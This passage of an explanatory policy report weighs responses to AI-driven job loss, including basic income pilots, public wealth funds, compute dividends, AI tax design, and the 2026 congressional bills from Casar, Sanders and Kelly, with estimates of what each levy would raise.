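Results from smaller trials are more encouraging. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. It found that the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the 30 randomised trials with published employment results. But only four of those trials gave the money to 500 people or more, and a small trial can easily show a gain or loss of a few points by chance.

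Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The advocacy group reviewed over 40 pilots and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes it counted, but not all of those programmes had a randomised control group. In the trial that Altman backed, both the recipients and the control group worked slightly more after three years than at the start, according to Riley. Without the control group, the researchers might have concluded that the cash raised employment, when it had actually held employment back.

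#### Objections to a national UBI

In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (2026), Joshua Bandoch of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Kevin Corinth urged the new Democratic Congress to reject UBI. They argue that it would weaken the incentive to work, risk renewed inflation, and cost trillions of dollars a year. They prefer work incentives, training and apprenticeships.

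The large trial supports the concern that a UBI would reduce work, at least in today's economy. It may understate the effect, because recipients knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them more reason to keep their jobs than a permanent UBI would. An essay from the Hoover Institution adds that if a large UBI let millions of people never work, everyone else would lose the goods and services those people would have produced.

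That loss is real only if employers need the workers. The trial took place in an economy with plenty of jobs, so its results are almost no guide to an economy in which AI could do the same work more cheaply. Training and apprenticeships also help only if there are jobs afterward. People who expect a lasting scarcity of jobs can accept the trial's results and still support UBI, but those results are a good reason not to introduce it while employers are hiring.

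Whether UBI would cause inflation depends on how the government paid for it. If it borrowed $3.2 trillion a year while the economy produced no more than before, prices would rise. If it raised taxes instead, lower spending by some people would offset much of the extra spending by others. Rapid growth from AI would also give people more to buy, although landlords in cities that build little housing could still take part of the payment by raising rents. The pilots can't settle this because they gave money to too few people to affect prices.

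### A public wealth fund

A wealth fund would give people income from capital, which most lack. Gardels notes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares. If AI moves income from wages to profits, that group will receive most of it unless ownership changes.

Alaska has run such a fund for half a century. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to set aside at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, which come mostly from oil. Managers invest the money around the world in shares, bonds, property and other assets. The state can spend the earnings but not the principal, and since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend to residents, including children. A 2018 law limits what the state withdraws each year to about 5% of the fund's average value. Legislators then divide the money between dividends and public services, so the dividend depends on politics as well as markets.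 The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, although part-time work had increased. This is useful evidence because the dividend, unlike the pilots, is permanent and goes to nearly everyone, but it is far too small to live on.

A national fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. At Alaska's withdrawal rate, paying every American adult $1,000 a year would take a fund of about $5.3 trillion, and paying $1,000 a month would take $64 trillion. If the government put in $100 billion a year, paid out nothing, and earned 5% above inflation, the fund would hold about $3.3 trillion after 20 years, enough for a dividend of roughly $620 a year. A fund could therefore support people who lose their jobs in 2028 only if it started with a very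 large stake.

Alaska could build its fund from oil on state land, but the federal government has no comparable claim on AI profits. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman proposed creating one through an "American Equity Fund". Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay a similar levy in cash. The fund would distribute both to every adult citizen. Altman estimated that within a decade this could pay each adult about $13,500 a year, slightly more than a UBI of $1,000 a month. The fund could pay this much so soon because it would work more like a tax that is paid out immediately than like Alaska's fund, which saves its principal.

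The Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 is more like Alaska's. In the passage Gardels quotes, the fund would hold diversified, long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and companies that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". OpenAI did not specify how the fund would be seeded or how large the fund or its dividend would be, and its wording would allow the returns to be spent on something else.

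How the government obtains the shares matters as much as how many it gets. If it buys them at market prices, it pays for the AI profits investors already expect, so the public gains only from profits above those expectations. If companies give the shares or pay them as tax, the public gets the expected profits too, but existing shareholders bear the cost and will probably resist.

A public fund is attractive as a hedge. If AI pushes wages down and profits up, the fund's dividends rise when people need them most. If competition among AI companies passes the gains to customers through lower prices, the fund earns less but people can buy more with their money. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) compared long-term scenarios for the US economy and favoured policies that work across them. A diversified fund does reasonably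 well by that standard, because the country would still own useful assets if AI fell short of expectations.

Anthropic prefers individual accounts to a shared fund, at least at first. The federal government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. With an annual return of 5% above inflation, that grows to about $2,400 by age 18. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to working-age adults, starting with young people and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and let account holders spend the money on retraining or moving. It concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for a permanent job loss soon.

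Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter companion page, objects that the accounts can hold only index funds. But broad index funds already include the large listed technology companies, and Anthropic would benefit from any rule that steered public savings towards AI shares.

### A compute dividend

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman also wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power that runs a future model, and could use it, sell it, or donate it to something like cancer research.

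The value of a person's share of AI depends heavily on how the share is defined. If each person gets a billion tokens a year (tokens are the small units of text or data that models process) and a million tokens sell for $2, the share is worth $2,000 a year. If the price then falls by 90%, the owner can still run the same amount of AI but can sell the share for only $200, and rent will not have fallen by as much.

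A fixed percentage of all computing capacity would hold its value better than a fixed amount, because lower prices might lead people to use far more computing. Even so, the sums are modest. If buyers spent $1 trillion a year on AI computing and American adults split a tenth of the capacity equally, each share would be worth about $375 a year.

Most people who had lost their wages would need to sell their shares, because landlords and supermarkets would still want dollars. The likely buyers are businesses that use a lot of AI, and they would rather sign one large contract than deal with millions of households, so brokers would have to pool the shares and would charge for it. If nearly everyone sold at once, buyers could also push the price down.

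Cash avoids these problems because someone with $375 can spend it on computing or on food. A compute dividend is better than cash mainly if AI companies ration access, so that money alone can't buy enough computing, or if computing becomes much more expensive and a fixed cash payment doesn't keep up. It would also suit people who have a business idea and the skills to run AI agents, but they are probably not the ones who most need help.

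Altman's later comments put more weight on ownership. On Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, he said that he had once been very excited about UBI but now thought people also needed agency and a say in the future. He said he would want an ownership share in what AI creates rather than a monthly cheque. He still floated dividing some of the world's AI tokens equally among everyone. A share in a fund fits his wish for ownership better than tokens do, because its owner can benefit from AI's growth without having to use or sell computing power.

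## Who would pay, and what was proposed in 2026?

Insurance, cash payments and wealth funds all need funding, and the federal government raises most of its revenue from the wages that AI might displace. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate that taxes on labour provide about three quarters of federal revenue. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of the total and individual income taxes about 49%. A fifth of the individual income tax comes from business and investment income.

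In the earlier example of a worker on $60,000, the worker and employer together owe $9,180 in payroll tax. If the worker is single and has no children, they also owe about $5,000 in federal income tax, so the government collects roughly $14,200. If free software did the job, the employer's profit would rise by about $64,600, which is the salary plus the employer's half of the payroll tax. Corporate tax at 21% would take about $13,600 of that, so the government would lose only about $600.

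So a shift from wages to profits doesn't have to ruin the public finances, but profits are much easier to shelter than wages. An employer that replaces a worker with AI pays an AI company for the software, and the AI company spends the money on data centres. Federal law lets the AI company deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the first year, as Leddy explains in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, so it may report no taxable profit for years. Its shareholders get richer as the share price rises, but they owe no tax on that gain until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs generally never pay tax on it. The government loses more when the displaced worker is well paid, because the top income tax rate is 37%. Social Security loses the payroll tax on the worker's wages in every case.

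Higher taxes on the remaining wages can't fill the gap for long. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) makes this argument using a model in which output is Y = AK^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. Workers receive a fraction 1 − α of output, so a wage tax at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of output. If workers receive 60%, a 25% tax raises 15% of output. If their share falls to 20%, the same tax raises 5%, and raising 15% again would take a 75% rate, at which many people would work less. As α approaches 1, the most that any wage tax can raise as a share of output approaches zero.

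OpenAI's April paper suggested protecting Social Security and Medicaid with higher taxes on capital, including "sustained AI-driven returns". Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) points out how far this departs from Republican policy since Reagan. The top rate on capital gains is 20%, and the 2017 tax law cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21%. But in the example above, a corporate rate of 22% would be enough to replace the lost revenue, provided the profit was reported as taxable. Higher rates do little about gains that nobody has to report. To address this, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that Leddy cites, proposes taxing some gains as they accrue or when they pass to heirs.

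### Which taxes suit which stage

Korinek and Lockwood think the right tax depends on how far AI has progressed. As long as people still buy most of what the economy produces, even if they do little of the work, the main tax should fall on consumption. A consumption tax applies when people spend money, whether it came from wages, dividends or inherited wealth, and it doesn't penalise investment. The US federal government has no value-added tax (VAT), but many other advanced countries already have one that could cover AI services.

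The usual complaint about consumption taxes is that they take a larger share of poorer people's income, because poorer people spend more of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood reply that a government can tax each person's income minus savings, at rates that rise with the amount, or return the revenue through benefits. Under the first option, someone who earned $200,000 and saved $80,000 would pay tax on $120,000.

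Consumption taxes would fail in a more extreme economy, where AI systems ran companies by themselves and put nearly all the proceeds into more data centres and power plants. People would buy little of that output, so there would be little consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly in that case. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. A 4% tax on $10 trillion of AI capital would raise $400 billion a year. A higher rate would give people more now but slow later growth too much, and a lower one would make them wait too long for the benefits.

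Economic rents are worth taxing at any stage. A rent is any return above the minimum an investor needs to invest. If a company would build a model for a return of $8 on every $100, and a near-monopoly lets it earn $30, the extra $22 is rent. A tax on the $22 wouldn't stop the company from building the model. But rent is hard to distinguish from a reward for risk, since the same investors may have lost money on five other companies.

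By this reasoning, taxing computing hardware or robots is a mistake for now because it discourages investment. A token tax, which charges for AI use, makes sense for consumer chatbots but not for software that factories or laboratories use, because it would raise the price of everything made with that software. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but Anthropic had no part in the analysis. The main AI bills of 2026 mostly do not follow this advice.

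### Casar's tax on AI use

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House on 6 August. It would charge large AI companies the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The revenue tax would usually be higher, but the token tax would apply when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times what customers pay for them, for example because it gives many away. A company with $1 billion of AI revenue that processed $2 billion worth of tokens would owe $40 million rather than $30 million.

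Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and increase when it is higher. According to PRIA's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the measure used is U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them. That is a sensible choice because the headline rate, which was 4.0% in November, can fall when people give up looking.

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits and others to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care. Casar's plan tries to replace lost wages with wages from these new jobs, while Sanders's would replace them with dividends.

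### Sanders's half of the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in newly issued shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the Treasury, leaving existing shareholders with half of the company. Whenever it later issued shares to anyone else, including staff, it would have to issue more to the Treasury to keep the public's stake at half.

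The definition of an AI company extends well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic to include makers of AI chips, operators of large data centres, advanced robotics companies, and developers or sellers of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI business. It is hard to see how a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine, would do this.

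An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and put representatives on company boards. Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less costs, on payments to the public or on services such as health care and housing.

Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Altman floated a much smaller proposal, under which leading AI companies would each give 5% of their equity to a US fund. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that OpenAI was in early talks with the administration about such a deal. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that President Trump had shown interest in June, having already taken public stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed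 for doing the same with AI companies.

### Kelly's fund and the smaller bills

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a Senate bill on 24 September that would create an "AI Horizon Fund". Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) lists three taxes to pay for it: on digital advertising revenue, on AI use as measured by the data generated, and on AI companies' "excess profits". Korinek and Lockwood's argument about rents supports the profits tax most strongly, but that tax would raise little while AI companies spend so heavily. The advertising tax could raise money sooner because advertising already makes money.

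Congress would seed Kelly's fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. The fund would pay for training and small-business programmes and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $60,000 a year would receive about $22,500 over those 26 weeks.

Other Democrats proposed raising money from data centres. Leddy describes a draft from Ron Wyden that would end several of their tax breaks and tax their operators' gross receipts, with priority given to helping people displaced by AI. Andrea Salinas's bill would charge data centres a cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, raising an estimated $1.76 billion a year. That money would go to housing, public lands and infrastructure projects rather than to replacing lost wages. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that Wyden followed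 on 23 October with a separate bill to extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment jumps.

Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution calling for a federal job guarantee paying at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Full-time work at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year.

The bipartisan bills are cheaper and more cautious. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, sponsored by two senators from each party, would track layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor and study rapid retraining, Osmonbekov reports. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give employers a tax credit for 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Better layoff data would help every other scheme, although the data would still leave out people whom companies never hired.

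### How much the levies would raise

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026). Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press article "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026). The table applies several levies to these figures and divides the proceeds among 267 million American adults.

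| Levy | What it applies to | Yearly yield | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% revenue tax | $100 billion of revenue | $3 billion | $11 |
| 5% stake, paying out 5% a year | OpenAI at $850 billion | $2.1 billion | $8 |
| 50% stake, paying out 4% a year | Anthropic at $1.75 trillion | $35 billion | $131 |
| 50% stake, paying out 5% a year | Anthropic at $1.75 trillion | $44 billion | $164 |

The revenue estimate leaves out other companies that sell AI, such as Google and Microsoft, which lowers it. It also assumes that all the revenue is taxable and that the tax doesn't reduce sales, which may inflate it. At $75,000 per job, including health insurance, $3 billion would pay for 40,000 jobs, less than a third of the job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026. If revenue grew tenfold, the tax would raise $30 billion, about 1% of the cost of paying every adult $1,000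 a month. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% token tax, but that rate would bring in only $10 billion at July's revenue.

Sanders promises more because his bill covers more companies. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% payout would give every American, including children, over $1,000 a year. He told reporters the amount would probably rise as AI prospered, according to Gizmodo.

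But the fund would hold shares rather than cash. Under Sanders's bill, no payout could require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends unless the commission chose to sell. For the fund to receive $44 billion from Anthropic, the company would have to pay about $88 billion in dividends, because private shareholders would own the other half. That is close to the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in July, before chips and other expenses. Large dividends are plausible only if the companies' profits eventually justify their share prices. Selling shares would raise cash sooner but would lower the share price and shrink the public's stake.

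### Would the taxes do more harm than good?

Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy quotes, warn that a tax specifically on AI would slow its adoption without raising enough to make much difference to the national debt. They would rather reform capital taxation as a whole. Casar replies in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that his tax would help cancel the tax break companies get when they automate a job.

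Employers do get a tax break for replacing workers with software, since they owe $4,590 in payroll tax on a $60,000 salary and none on $60,000 of software. If the AI company passed on a 3% tax in full, the software would cost $1,800 more, which would close about two fifths of the gap. But if software that can do the job costs $6,000, the tax adds only $180, and no employer would keep a $60,000 worker to avoid it. At these rates, the tax would save few jobs and slow adoption only slightly. Both effects would grow if unemployment pushed the rates up.

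Token counts are also a poor measure of value. A model may use thousands of tokens on a joke and a few hundred on a valuable legal clause. Casar's proposal reduces this problem by taxing the tokens' market value rather than their number, but someone would still have to set that value when a company includes AI in a $30 office subscription. The revenue tax has the same problem, since the company could attribute most of the $30 to the word processor.

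Collecting payment is harder still for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under Casar's bill, a company that uses such a model to cut workforce costs would pay. Few companies would volunteer that this was their reason, and proving it would be as hard as proving that AI caused a particular layoff.

Companies could also move abroad. Sanders's bill would keep treating an AI company as American after a foreign merger if its old shareholders still owned more than half of the combined company, or if it kept its management and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income in the United States. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in the foreign country. Such rules make it harder for a company to change its nationality only on paper, but they don't stop founders from starting their next company elsewhere. The Tax Foundation similarly objects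 that ending tax breaks for American data centres could send the investment abroad. A tax on sales to American customers would be harder to avoid, because it would still apply if a company moved its servers abroad.

The share levy has bigger legal problems, and shareholders would almost certainly sue over it. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which is unworkable for a tax on shares. Congress must also pay compensation when it takes private property. Sanders's bill labels the levy an excise tax, which would avoid the population rule if the courts accepted the label.

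Sanders justifies his proposal by arguing that AI companies built their products on humanity's books, art, code and conversations without paying for them. This is a good argument for some public claim on the companies that trained models, but it doesn't explain why the claim should be half or why it should extend to a chipmaker.

The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* focuses on how much control the commission would have. The commission would hold half the votes in competing companies, and its board members could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with at most four from one party. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but a single owner of half an industry will find coordination hard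 to avoid. Sanders wants this control so that the public can block harmful decisions and slow AI down. He thinks the alternative is leaving those decisions to a few billionaires.

Sanders also argues that the companies, not the government, would bear the loss if AI shares fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fall would reduce the public's dividends, and services that depended on the fund would need other funding.

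Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* objects to Kelly's fund because AI companies already pay taxes. *Kelly Releases AI for America* argues that they should also help cover the costs AI brings, such as higher unemployment and higher electricity bills. Whether they already pay enough depends on how much of their gain ever becomes taxable profit.

### The politics

Neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had a co-sponsor in late September, according to Roll Call. Casar's had three by 20 August, all Democrats. OpenAI and Anthropic did not tell Osmonbekov whether they supported the proposed taxes or public stakes, although both had endorsed the general idea of sharing AI's gains.

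The idea of a public share reached the campaign trail in Texas, where James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, put an "AI dividend" at the centre of his economic platform. He told a crowd in Arlington that "we want our royalty checks". Knight (2026), in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*, lists the dividend alongside more familiar promises on the minimum wage, child care and medical debt.

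Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but not because of any proposal for a dividend. According to Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had still become much more likely.

The 2026 bills expire when the new Congress takes over in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats could then pass a tax through the Senate by simple majority under the budget rules, but President Trump would still have to sign it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Trump's interest in public stakes may make shared ownership easier to agree on than a new tax. But if OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the 5% that Altman has suggested, and the fund paid out 5% a year, each adult would receive only about $24 a year.
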